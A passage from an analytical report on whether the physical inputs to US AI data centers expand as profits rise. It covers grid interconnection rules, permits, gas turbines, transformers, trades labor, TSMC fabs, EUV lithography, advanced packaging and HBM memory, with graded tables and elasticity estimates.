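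Interruptible service also works only while the region has enough power outside peak hours. When it approved the faster track for plants, FERC (2026) noted that PJM's auction for the year starting in mid-2027 ended 6.6 GW short of what the region needs for reliable service. If data centers keep arriving sooner than new plants, there will be more hours of shortage, and each new flexible customer will make the service worse for the rest.

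### New rules for large loads

Most of the activity in 2026 has concerned the rules for connecting large loads. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to consider standard procedures for these connections. In June 2026 FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates either to justify their existing rules within 60 days or to propose new ones. The order did not include ERCOT, because FERC has little authority over the Texas grid. It covered subjects including how operators study large loads, who pays for upgrades, and whether customers who can reduce their use should have a separate service. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

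PJM's attempts show how slowly this can go, even with pressure from the White House. In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve a plan for large loads entering service after June 2027. According to POWER Magazine, in a shortage the plan would have cut power to customers of 50 MW or more that had not brought enough new generating capacity before cutting power to customers who are paid to reduce their use. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory. FERC also denied a complaint, reported by RTO Insider, in which PJM's independent market monitor sought to establish that PJM could reject large loads.

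On November 16, PJM tried again with its Fast Energization plan, which would study new plants and large loads together in one year and demand money and proof of readiness earlier. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes proposals that other operators filed the same day, covering flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer accounting of costs. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) argues that PJM's combined process would slow both new plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large buyers of electricity, so the customers PJM wants to help are not united behind the plan. A combined study could also spread delays, since a plant that withdraws might force PJM to restudy the data centers in the same group.

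SPP has been quicker. Within six months FERC approved SPP's special studies for large loads, its interruptible service and a separate process for power plants that serve only a large load no more than two substations away. This last process gives a rich builder a clear way to shorten the wait, since it can pay for a nearby plant that avoids the general queue.

The states matter too, because they regulate the utilities that sell power to most data centers. In January 2026 the governors of PJM's 13 states asked PJM to buy extra capacity and charge the cost to suppliers whose new data centers had neither brought their own capacity nor agreed to interruptions. Delmarva Power, a utility in PJM, has proposed a special rate class for customers of 25 MW or more and an application process for those of 50 MW or more. Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires customers with new loads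 of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose any similar request they are pursuing elsewhere in the state. Sites connected after 2025 must also accept power cuts in a grid emergency.

These rules could matter more than any change in price. Regulators can create an interruptible service with one decision, and builders already willing to pay can then use it immediately. Profits may influence the timing, since richer companies lobby harder, but evidence from 2026 suggests that a rule change takes from half a year to several years, depending on the region.

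### Permits and local opposition

Permit fees are under 1% of a data center's cost, and a builder cannot legally pay an official to decide faster, but it can still use money to shorten the wait. It can apply for permits in several places and build where the first approval arrives. It can also choose places that are inclined to approve projects, such as Abilene, where an air permit took eleven days. Finally, it can offer the community something in return, and a more profitable project can afford a better offer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments formalize this bargain by giving faster reviews to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments.

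Local opposition is harder to deal with, because a town may refuse a project whatever the developer offers. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, halted new data center applications for a year after residents objected to a proposed project. A developer can challenge such a halt in court, but the year may end before the judge rules. Lawsuits against individual refusals have a better chance of saving time. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a very large data center. The developer and landowners sued, claiming that the township was illegally excluding a lawful use of land. The township, which is small and could not easily have afforded to fight the suit, settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. Opponents can also sue, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that environmental lawsuits and public distrust can delay projects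 for years.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unlikely to take effect but regard the opposition behind it as a genuine popular movement.

Opposition seems likely to grow with the buildout. A town may accept one data center and refuse the fifth, and people who live nowhere near a site object to their electricity bills. According to Works in Progress, the cost of securing enough capacity in PJM's auction jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025, partly because of the slow queue for connecting power plants. If 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more had been connected, the auction would have cost 63% less. Delays in connecting plants can therefore raise bills, which can increase resistance to data centers. Consumer advocates from several states have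 already complained to FERC about affordability.

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted about $64 billion of US projects that opponents had blocked or delayed up to March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. The increase is hard to interpret because companies were also announcing many more projects, and larger ones, so the total would have risen even if communities had refused the same share as before. Delayed projects may also still open later or somewhere else.

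Higher profits would reduce the number of approvals only if communities refused a much larger share of proposals. Suppose developers propose 100 sites a year and communities refuse 10%, leaving 90. If higher profits doubled the proposals to 200, approvals would fall below 90 only if communities refused more than 55%. If they refused 30%, developers would still get 140 approvals. Ordinary local resistance would therefore weaken the effect of higher profits without reversing it. A statewide or national moratorium, however, would stop every project at once and leave developers nowhere nearby to move.

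If profits fell, speculators would leave the queue first, fewer towns would face a second or third proposal, and the remaining builders might get connections and permits sooner. That would offset part of any slowdown in construction.

### Grades

These grades apply to the United States in late 2026.

| Limit | Grade | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and places in the interconnection queue | Barely responds to price | Grid operators auction places, or let customers pay for extra study staff and finish sooner as a result |
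| Grid upgrades | Responds within several years | Builders who pay the whole cost get lines and substations much sooner than those who don't |
| Sites with a working connection | Barely responds for the industry as a whole, though one buyer can outbid another within a year | Rising prices bring many more connected sites onto the market |
| Interruptible connections | Responds within about a year where the rules allow them, and barely elsewhere | SPP's new service connects very few customers, or cuts them off for hundreds of hours a year |
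| Ordinary permits | Responds within about a year, mostly because builders can move | Approvals slow down in places that have welcomed data centers, such as Texas |
| Local and political opposition | Barely responds to price, and may tighten as profits rise | The share of proposals that communities refuse stays flat as construction grows, or a large state adopts a moratorium |

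## Do makers of turbines and transformers expand when demand rises?

Manufacturers do make more turbines and transformers when prices rise, but much of the increase won't arrive until about 2030. A data center on the grid needs transformers and switchgear, as does the substation that feeds it, while a data center off the grid needs machines to generate its own electricity. All of this equipment comes from factories, so no queue rule or town vote fixes the quantity, and output can grow in response to higher prices.

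### Heavy gas turbines

A single heavy gas turbine can produce several hundred megawatts. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan make most of these turbines, and all three have far more orders than they can fill soon.

GE Vernova counts firm orders for gas turbines together with slot reservations, which hold a customer's place in the production schedule. The total was 62 GW in October 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). Utility Dive reported at the time that the chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected it to approach 70 GW by December, but it reached 83 GW. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the total was 116 GW by July 2026 and that customers were reserving deliveries for 2031. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW at the end of September and expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

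GE Vernova's output is much smaller than its new orders. The company signed 52 GW of new agreements between January and September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report. If its total under contract rose from 83 to 122 GW in that time, about 13 GW must have left its factories. At that rate, the existing contracts would take about seven years to fill.

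The other two makers are in a similar position, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). Siemens Energy has a backlog of 69 GW and expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year, with a wait of about three years. Since 2025 it has added capacity for about 30 more medium-sized turbines, and it plans to add capacity for 15 more. Mitsubishi has more than 30 GW of orders and intends to double its 2024 capacity, but its chief financial officer warned that this didn't mean booking twice as many orders immediately. GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks it will do so only if future orders become firm.

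Prices have risen quickly. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% above the 2025 level. Combining this with the expansion plan gives a rough elasticity over four years:

50% more output ÷ 50% higher price = 1.0

The true elasticity is probably below 1. Prices were already rising before 2025, so makers are responding to an increase of more than 50%. The elasticity would be 0.5 if the whole increase was 100%, or if the increase was 50% but GE Vernova builds only half of the extra capacity. However, smaller turbines cost more per kilowatt, so part of the 50% may reflect customers buying smaller turbines, which would make the elasticity higher. A range of 0.5 to 1 over four years seems reasonable.

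The response in the first year is much weaker. Even if GE Vernova added its extra 10 GW in four equal steps, output would be only 12.5% higher after one year, an elasticity of 0.25. Factories tend to add most of their output near the end of an expansion, so the actual elasticity may be closer to 0.1.

### Why makers hold back

In the late 1990s several US states opened power generation to competition, and independent companies ordered large numbers of turbines so they could sell electricity there. Power prices then fell, Enron collapsed, and lenders withdrew. The independent companies cancelled their orders, leaving the makers with more factory capacity than they needed. Demand slumped again in the years before the pandemic, according to *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*, an analysis from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie by Seiple, Hertz-Shargel and Flowers.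 They report that makers won't invest heavily unless they are confident that demand will stay steady for more than 20 years.

Some buyers can reduce a maker's risk. A regulated utility can promise to pay for a turbine years ahead, because its regulator lets it recover reasonable costs from customers. Data center companies can put money down, but a deposit of 10 or 15% protects a maker only if one buyer backs out and the next company in line takes the turbine. If demand collapsed across the industry, there would be no other buyer, and a deposit of that size would not pay for an idle factory.

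Makers also depend on their suppliers. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine work in gas hotter than their melting point, so foundries cast them from nickel alloys with cooling channels inside. The few foundries that can do this also supply jet engine makers. A new assembly hall won't raise a turbine company's output unless the foundries expand too, and they will do so only if they also expect the boom to last.

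Manufacturers are cautious about expanding even though they have the money to do it. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reports that GE Vernova expects $16 to $17 billion of free cash flow in 2026 and has doubled its share buyback authorization to $20 billion. Its margin before interest, taxes and depreciation rose by about seven percentage points in a year. Much of that gain is scarcity rent, and a good part of it is going to shareholders. A company with few competitors can profit from a shortage, which gives it another reason not to expand quickly.

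Doubt about AI may now be less of a reason for manufacturers not to expand. The physicist Lovins (2025) warned of an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars and recalled that in 1999 the US coal industry expected information technology to need half the country's electricity by 2020. He estimated that AI's technical efficiency was quadrupling each year. However, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes only about 40% more efficient each year, while the power needed to train frontier models has doubled annually. Strazik talks of several decades of growth, but in July 2026 he still would not say when customers would commit to deliveries in 2032.

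New competitors could weaken the big three's hold on the market. Sonal Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026) reports that the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the US. Doosan of South Korea is supplying about 2 GW of turbines to xAI. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI Power Crisis* (2026) describes at least 12 makers that each have orders of more than 400 MW for US data centers. But Doosan spent over a decade developing its turbine, and a new design usually takes seven to ten years. The companies entering the market now started long before the AI boom, and a company that began designing a turbine today would probably miss the boom.

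### Transformers and switchgear

Transformers change the voltage of electricity, and switchgear directs it and cuts it off when something fails. Electrical equipment, including these, makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but the data center can't run without it. Before 2020, a large transformer usually took 24 to 30 months to arrive. The wait is now as long as five years, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report from April 2026.

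Transformer makers are expanding at about the same pace as turbine makers. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity 50% by 2030 (Penrod 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It is also converting a gas turbine factory to make transformers, which eases the transformer shortage but worsens the turbine shortage. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova bought in 2026, has spent about $300 million on US and Mexican plants for sales in 2028 (call summary in StatementDog, *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). A 50% expansion over four years gives an elasticity of 1.0 if it responds to a 50% price rise, and 0.5 if prices have doubled.

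Three things make it hard to increase transformer production faster. Transformer cores need a special electrical steel that few mills produce. Workers wind the coils of large units mostly by hand, a skill that takes years to learn well. Small parts can also hold up a whole transformer. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports waits of three to five years for certain bushings, the insulated parts that carry current through a transformer's casing.

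GE Vernova has responded partly by buying other companies. It paid about $5.3 billion for the rest of Prolec and has agreed to buy Trench, which makes bushings and other high-voltage equipment, reportedly for $9 billion. Neither deal by itself adds a factory. Acquisitions also inflate the company's reported growth. Revenue in its electrification business rose 51%, or about $1.3 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue grew 27%, but only 18% without acquisitions and similar effects, a gap of about $0.9 billion. If most of that gap came from Prolec, the electrification business grew roughly 16% without it, and part of that growth came from higher prices.

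Imports have responded to demand faster than factories have. US purchases of Chinese high-power transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, despite tariffs. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses equipment from the Chinese maker Sieyuan. They add that hyperscalers now order transformers and switchgear well before construction starts, and that buyers pay in advance to keep their places in line, which helps rich buyers because a smaller developer may not have the cash. Most important items still take more than a year to arrive, but the waits have stabilized somewhat.

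### Electricians and other trades

Builders can afford to pay much higher wages. If a site like Abilene employed 5,000 people for two years at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, labor would cost $2 billion. That is a little over 4% of the $46 billion that a 1.2 GW data center costs at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per GW. Doubling everyone's pay would add another 4%, less than the cost of a few months' delay. High pay and on-site housing can therefore bring workers to one project from across the country within months.

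The country as a whole can't do this so quickly, because an electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. Meanwhile, data centers take workers from housing, factories and the power plants they themselves need. Seiple and colleagues report that the contractors able to build gas plants are booking work through 2031, and that companies have asked nuclear technicians in their eighties to come back. Builders can reduce the need for labor by having factories assemble electrical and cooling equipment into modules, and Knuhtsen and colleagues expect this to help with the labor and equipment shortages.

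Modules don't remove the problem of inexperience, though. The developer DataOne used them at a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius and aimed to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Late equipment pushed the target to six months. The shell went up fast, but fitting the electrical and cooling systems took much longer, and the building took ten or eleven months in all, which is still quick for the industry.

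### Can builders pay their way around the shortage?

Epoch AI's argument that power costs little compared with chips holds even with less favorable numbers. A data center with 1 GW of computing equipment draws about 1.2 GW with cooling, or 10.5 terawatt-hours a year. Seiple and colleagues estimate that electricity from a new gas plant costs more than $100 per megawatt-hour, which makes the annual bill about $1 billion. The servers and networking cost $26 billion, or $6.5 billion a year if they last four years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined annual cost by about 14%.

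Building a private power plant also looks affordable. New gas plants reportedly cost about $2,700 per kilowatt, so a builder that needs 1.2 GW and installs 50% extra capacity to cover breakdowns would pay about $4.9 billion. By Carnegie's estimate, a year's delay would cost a data center of that size about $5.4 billion. The builder could therefore scrap the plant when the grid connection arrived and still gain money overall, if the plant had let the data center open a full year earlier.

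Only a large fall in profits would change this. By Dylan Patel's figures, the highest rental price for an H100 could fall by more than a third before the chip lost money, even if electricity cost twice as much.

Alternatives to a grid connection vary a good deal in price and speed. Smaller gas turbines and piston engines are the most familiar. Bits n Watts' *Power Before Chips* gives a range of 6 to 18 months to get on-site power running.

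Solar power needs no fuel, but it takes a lot of equipment. Panels in Texas average about a fifth of their maximum output, so each kilowatt of steady power takes at least 5 kilowatts of panels, plus roughly 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the night. If panels cost $1,000 per kilowatt installed and batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, the total for each kilowatt of steady power is $8,600, about three times the price of a gas plant. Fuel savings would recover some of the difference.

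| Source | Cost | Time to deliver | Volume and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant | About $2,700 per kW | Three years or more for the turbine | Tens of GW a year worldwide, with most slots taken until about 2030 |
| Smaller gas turbines | More per kW than large turbines | Months from stock, otherwise a year or several | About a dozen makers; noise and air pollution |
| Gas engines | Broadly similar to small turbines | Often one to two years | 1 GW takes 50 or more of the largest machines, with frequent maintenance |
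| Fuel cells | More per kW than turbines | Three to four months | Much less air pollution, but still dependent on a gas pipeline |
| Solar with batteries | Roughly $8,600 per kW of steady power | One to two years, depending on permits | About 25,000 acres per GW, and cloudy weeks require backup |

The main weakness in Epoch AI's argument is that one builder being able to afford the price doesn't mean there are enough machines for all of them. Orders have risen. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on the grid. Within a year it was tracking 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. But it expected only about 3 GW to be running by the end of the year. The 75 GW is roughly twice what GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together make in a year for the whole world.

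Some of the electricity that AI companies get this way would otherwise have gone to other customers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that so much capacity had gone to US data centers that many other customers had put off their decisions. AI companies can keep outbidding utilities and factories for a while, but this gets harder as their share of orders grows, and the grid also needs the power plants they displace.

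Builders who turn to on-site power can also face the public approvals they hoped to avoid. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in New Mexico that the developer STACK is building for Oracle. The original plan used gas turbines in two private grids, each with a permit limit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level that would have triggered stricter rules. State officials found that the two grids could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They extended the review and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments.

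In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. This solved the pollution problem, and Oracle no longer had to find scarce turbines. Oracle could buy different equipment quickly, but the fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. FERC staff then objected because the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office, which led to a full federal review. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

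CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* goes further than Epoch AI's other critics and calls power the significant binding constraint on AI progress. That may be true of many sites in 2026, but it may not last, because factories are expanding and builders have placed large orders for substitutes. Epoch AI seems right about the cost and about what a determined builder can do in a place like Abilene. But its estimate that shortages add only months of delay is too optimistic for the industry as a whole over the next two or three years, because most of the on-site equipment companies have ordered is not yet running.

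### Did builders cancel half of the capacity planned for 2026?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that close to half of the US data centers planned for the year would probably be delayed or canceled. According to Digital Watch's summary, the report used figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that about 12 GW was due to open in 2026 and only about a third of that was under construction. Others then repeated the claim with more certainty. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, says nearly half of the 12 GW is "already facing delays or cancellations". It also reports that spending on US data center construction through April was running at nearly four times the pace of a year earlier, which would be surprising if half the work had stopped.

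Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline had counted the wrong projects. Their satellite images showed that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, about as much as Sightline had found in the whole country. They think Sightline's list is mostly large public announcements, many from developers with no customer, no permits and no equipment on order. One such project, Data City, was announced as a 5 GW campus, with the first 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no sign of work there, and its developer's website has little more than a contact button.

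SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in the preceding six months for data centers that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they and others rent. This stability is limited evidence because a forecast can be stable and wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells the model it is defending. But the firm flagged several real delays before the companies admitted them, including one at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by only about 3% because of late deliveries, which is consistent with the small changes in the forecast.

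Bloomberg's figure may be roughly right for announced capacity, but it is wrong for capacity that had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Delays to serious projects seem to affect a few percent of the year's total, though some sites are affected much more. Most of the cancelled projects never ordered equipment, so they freed almost no turbines or transformers for other buyers.

### Grades

Long order books would delay the effect of lower expected profits on equipment deliveries. GE Vernova could lose half of its 122 GW order book and still have about three years of work at 20 GW a year. ServerNews reports that data center operators are only about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas equipment customers, though some utilities are also buying turbines to serve data centers. Planned expansions would be affected sooner, because makers have tied them to orders that customers have not yet confirmed.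 Much of the drop in output would therefore come around 2030.

| Input | Grade | If expected profits fell |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas turbines | Responds within several years; elasticity perhaps 0.1 to 0.25 after one year and 0.5 to 1 after four | Deliveries continue for years, but makers cut their plans for 2030 |
| Large transformers and switchgear | Responds within several years, with imports helping sooner | Waits shorten, and grid operators and factories take the free slots |
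| On-site power | Responds within about a year for one builder, and over two or three years for the industry | Builders drop the most expensive machines first, but only after a large fall |
| Electricians and other trades | Responds within about a year for one site, and over several years nationally | Wages fall and workers return to other construction |

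## Do chip factories, packaging lines and memory makers expand when demand rises?

A site with electricity earns nothing until it has chips, and only a few companies can make them. An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. TSMC prints processors on the wafer in a chip factory, or fab, using ASML machines that draw the circuits with light. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

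Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated these steps are by adding up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A step with one supplier scores 10,000, and a step with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. The most advanced lithography machines score 10,000, packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Production of the most advanced processors would also score at least 8,100, because TSMC makes about 90% of them, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

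When customers offer higher prices, these suppliers can build new capacity, which takes years. They can also switch existing capacity from phones, computers and other products to AI chips. This takes months, but they can only do it until little capacity is left to switch.

### How much capacity AI chips already use

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. The suppliers don't publish these shares.

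Epoch AI started with the number of chips each designer sold, which it infers mainly from company revenue, and added the stock that Nvidia and AMD were holding. It converted the chips into wafers and memory using their size, the number that fit on a wafer, and the share that work, then divided the results by world supply. It estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from the 3- to 5-nanometer generations, which AI chips use, by an estimated price per wafer. It based packaging supply on industry reports of TSMC's capacity, and HBM supply on the memory maker Micron's estimate of the market.

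All of these inputs are uncertain, but the errors would have to be huge to close a gap between 90% and 12%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) revises the figures slightly. It puts the four designers' share of packaging at 80–85% after TSMC expanded in 2025, their share of HBM at nearly all of it in the second half of that year, and their share of logic at about 11%. The HBM estimate is close to the maximum possible, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that the model assigns a 5% probability to the four companies using more HBM in 2025 than the world produced.

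AI chip designers' 90% share of HBM and this kind of packaging doesn't prove there was a shortage. Hardly anyone else wants either, so their share would be high even in a glut. But it does mean an AI company can't get much more of either by outbidding a phone maker. It may be able to get more logic wafers that way, because phones, computers and network equipment used most of them.

### Leading-edge logic

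Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 400,000 wafers of 3-nanometer chips and 576,000 of 5-nanometer chips in the last quarter of 2025. The total was about 30% higher than a year earlier.

Much of this growth came from using existing fabs more heavily. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% by the end of the year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Output of those wafers rose 64% between the first and last quarters. Going from 70% to 100% use explains an increase of 43%, which leaves about 15% for new or converted capacity:

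1.64 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.15

TSMC can't repeat the larger part of that increase, because the lines are now full. It can still convert 5-nanometer equipment to 3 nanometers, but that leaves fewer wafers for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which use the 5-nanometer generation.

New fabs take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in April that TSMC planned new 3-nanometer lines in southern Taiwan for the first half of 2027. By October TSMC had added another fab there, due in the first half of 2028. *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October earnings call, also lists 3-nanometer fabs in Arizona, due in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan, due in 2028. TSMC expects to more than double its capacity for 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, in 2027. It has nearly 20 fabs under construction, including packaging plants.

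This is a large change for TSMC. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report of the same call. The company spent $40.9 billion on new capacity in 2025, according to the investor news service Longport, and plans to spend $60 to $64 billion in 2026. For 2027, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion.

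TSMC's prices have moved much less than its spending. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometer wafer costs around $20,000. In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that meeting demand would take a long time but that he would keep prices stable (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time…’*). The usual elasticity formula is of little use here because it divides by the price change, which is close to zero. TSMC expands in response to the orders it expects, and its customers keep much of the scarcity rent.

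Stable prices also mean that TSMC chooses which customers get wafers, rather than selling to the highest bidder. It reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less. Epoch AI is probably right that AI chip designers could get wafers more easily than packaging or HBM in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 a higher offer no longer guaranteed wafers.

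If the four designers' wafer needs doubled every year from 12% of supply in 2025, and supply kept growing by 30% a year, their share would reach about 18% in 2026, 28% in 2027, 44% in 2028 and 67% in 2029. The actual room for growth is smaller, because AI data centers also need network chips and central processors made on the same lines, and the newest AI chips are all moving to 3 nanometers. Still, phones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Dylan Patel's view that AI companies have little left to take from phones and computers therefore seems too strong for logic chips, though it fits memory better.

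### Why TSMC does not build faster

TSMC could afford to build faster. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating profit was 58.7% of revenue, it spent about 30% of revenue on new capacity, and it held about $126 billion in cash and securities.

TSMC worries most that the orders might disappear. During the chip shortage that began early in the pandemic, many customers ordered more than they needed to make sure they got enough. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with idle plants. TSMC now tries to check demand itself. Wei said in October that it plans capacity with its customers and its customers' customers, and that it has sent its own teams to inspect data center construction and power supply in the United States. According to 박, it also looks at cloud companies' finances. After these checks, TSMC still expects demand to exceed supply, and 박 reports that it thinks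 supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei was more cautious in 郑's report, saying he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests.

If TSMC's checks show that too few data centers can get electricity, it will plan fewer fabs, so a power shortage in 2026 could reduce the supply of chips in 2029. CNAS describes a similar effect among buyers, who order fewer chips when they expect not to have enough power.

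TSMC also depends on its equipment suppliers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026), which summarizes a Taiwanese news report, says that by July TSMC had raised its forecast of equipment purchases for 2026 to about 1.9 times the original figure, and that a senior vice president called the supply chain unprepared. Over roughly the same period, the midpoint of TSMC's spending plan rose by only about 15%, from $54 billion to $62 billion, possibly because TSMC will receive and pay for many of the extra machines after 2026.

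Higher costs abroad are a lesser reason. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, now about 66%, by three to four percentage points over the next few years.

Competition may be making TSMC more willing to expand. Ben Thompson argued that only a serious rival would persuade it to take more risk. In October Wei said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others and was considering a site in Texas. He also confirmed talks about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build chip factories, but insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared plant. TSMC usually didn't add capacity for a generation of chips after reaching its target, but it has dropped that practice with its new 3-nanometer fabs.

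None of this helps much in 2026, because supply still reflects the lower spending of 2023 and 2024. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei as saying in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck."

### Lithography machines

The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. TSMC needs them for processors, and memory makers increasingly need them too. One of these machines weighs 165 tons, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

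ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, so in the short run a chipmaker that offers more money mostly moves ahead of another chipmaker in the queue. ASML can expand, but it depends on specialist suppliers such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and those suppliers won't add capacity unless they expect the boom to last. Turbine makers depend on blade foundries in the same way, but three companies make most large turbines.

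As with electricity, price is a small obstacle for buyers, since an input like this is only a small part of the final product's cost. Akimitsu points out that the danger is being unable to get it at all. The same reasoning applies when profits fall, since a chipmaker earning half as much on each AI chip might still want every machine ASML could deliver.

In October 2026 TSMC's chief financial officer described equipment supply in general as tight. TSMC can get more from the machines it owns, including by converting older lines and improving output per machine. It will not use ASML's newest EUV machines, called High-NA, until 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. These measures can put off a shortage of EUV machines, but Patel's forecast that lithography will be the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029 is still plausible, because TSMC and the memory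 makers are all equipping new fabs over the same few years.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging is the best example in the chip chain of a shortage that money and time mostly fixed. It was the tightest limit on AI chips in 2023, and again in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded with a rapid expansion of CoWoS, its packaging process, shown here in industry estimates collected by Epoch AI:

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth, using midpoints |
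|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times |

That is nearly a sevenfold increase in three years. The wiring in a package is much coarser than the circuits in a processor, so TSMC can build a packaging line without EUV machines and faster than a leading-edge fab. Price doesn't seem to have been a major obstacle either, since Epoch AI estimates that packaging fell from 19% to 15% of the cost of AI chip components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025.

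The shortage has eased but not ended. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of limited packaging capacity. Packages are also getting larger, so fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC now makes packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure (858 square millimeters), and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. By area alone, a wafer has room for 16 of the current large packages but only 5 of the largest planned ones, and fewer in practice because the packages are square and the wafer is round. If packages grew that much, tripling packaging capacity could produce roughly the same number of chips, though each would be much more powerful.

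### Memory, and what phones and computers gave up

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that HBM sales rose from about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Memory fabs take years to build, so new fabs alone couldn't have produced that growth. HBM is made by stacking DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and the makers also switched wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. US designers also used some HBM supply that had previously gone to China. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls stopped most of that trade.

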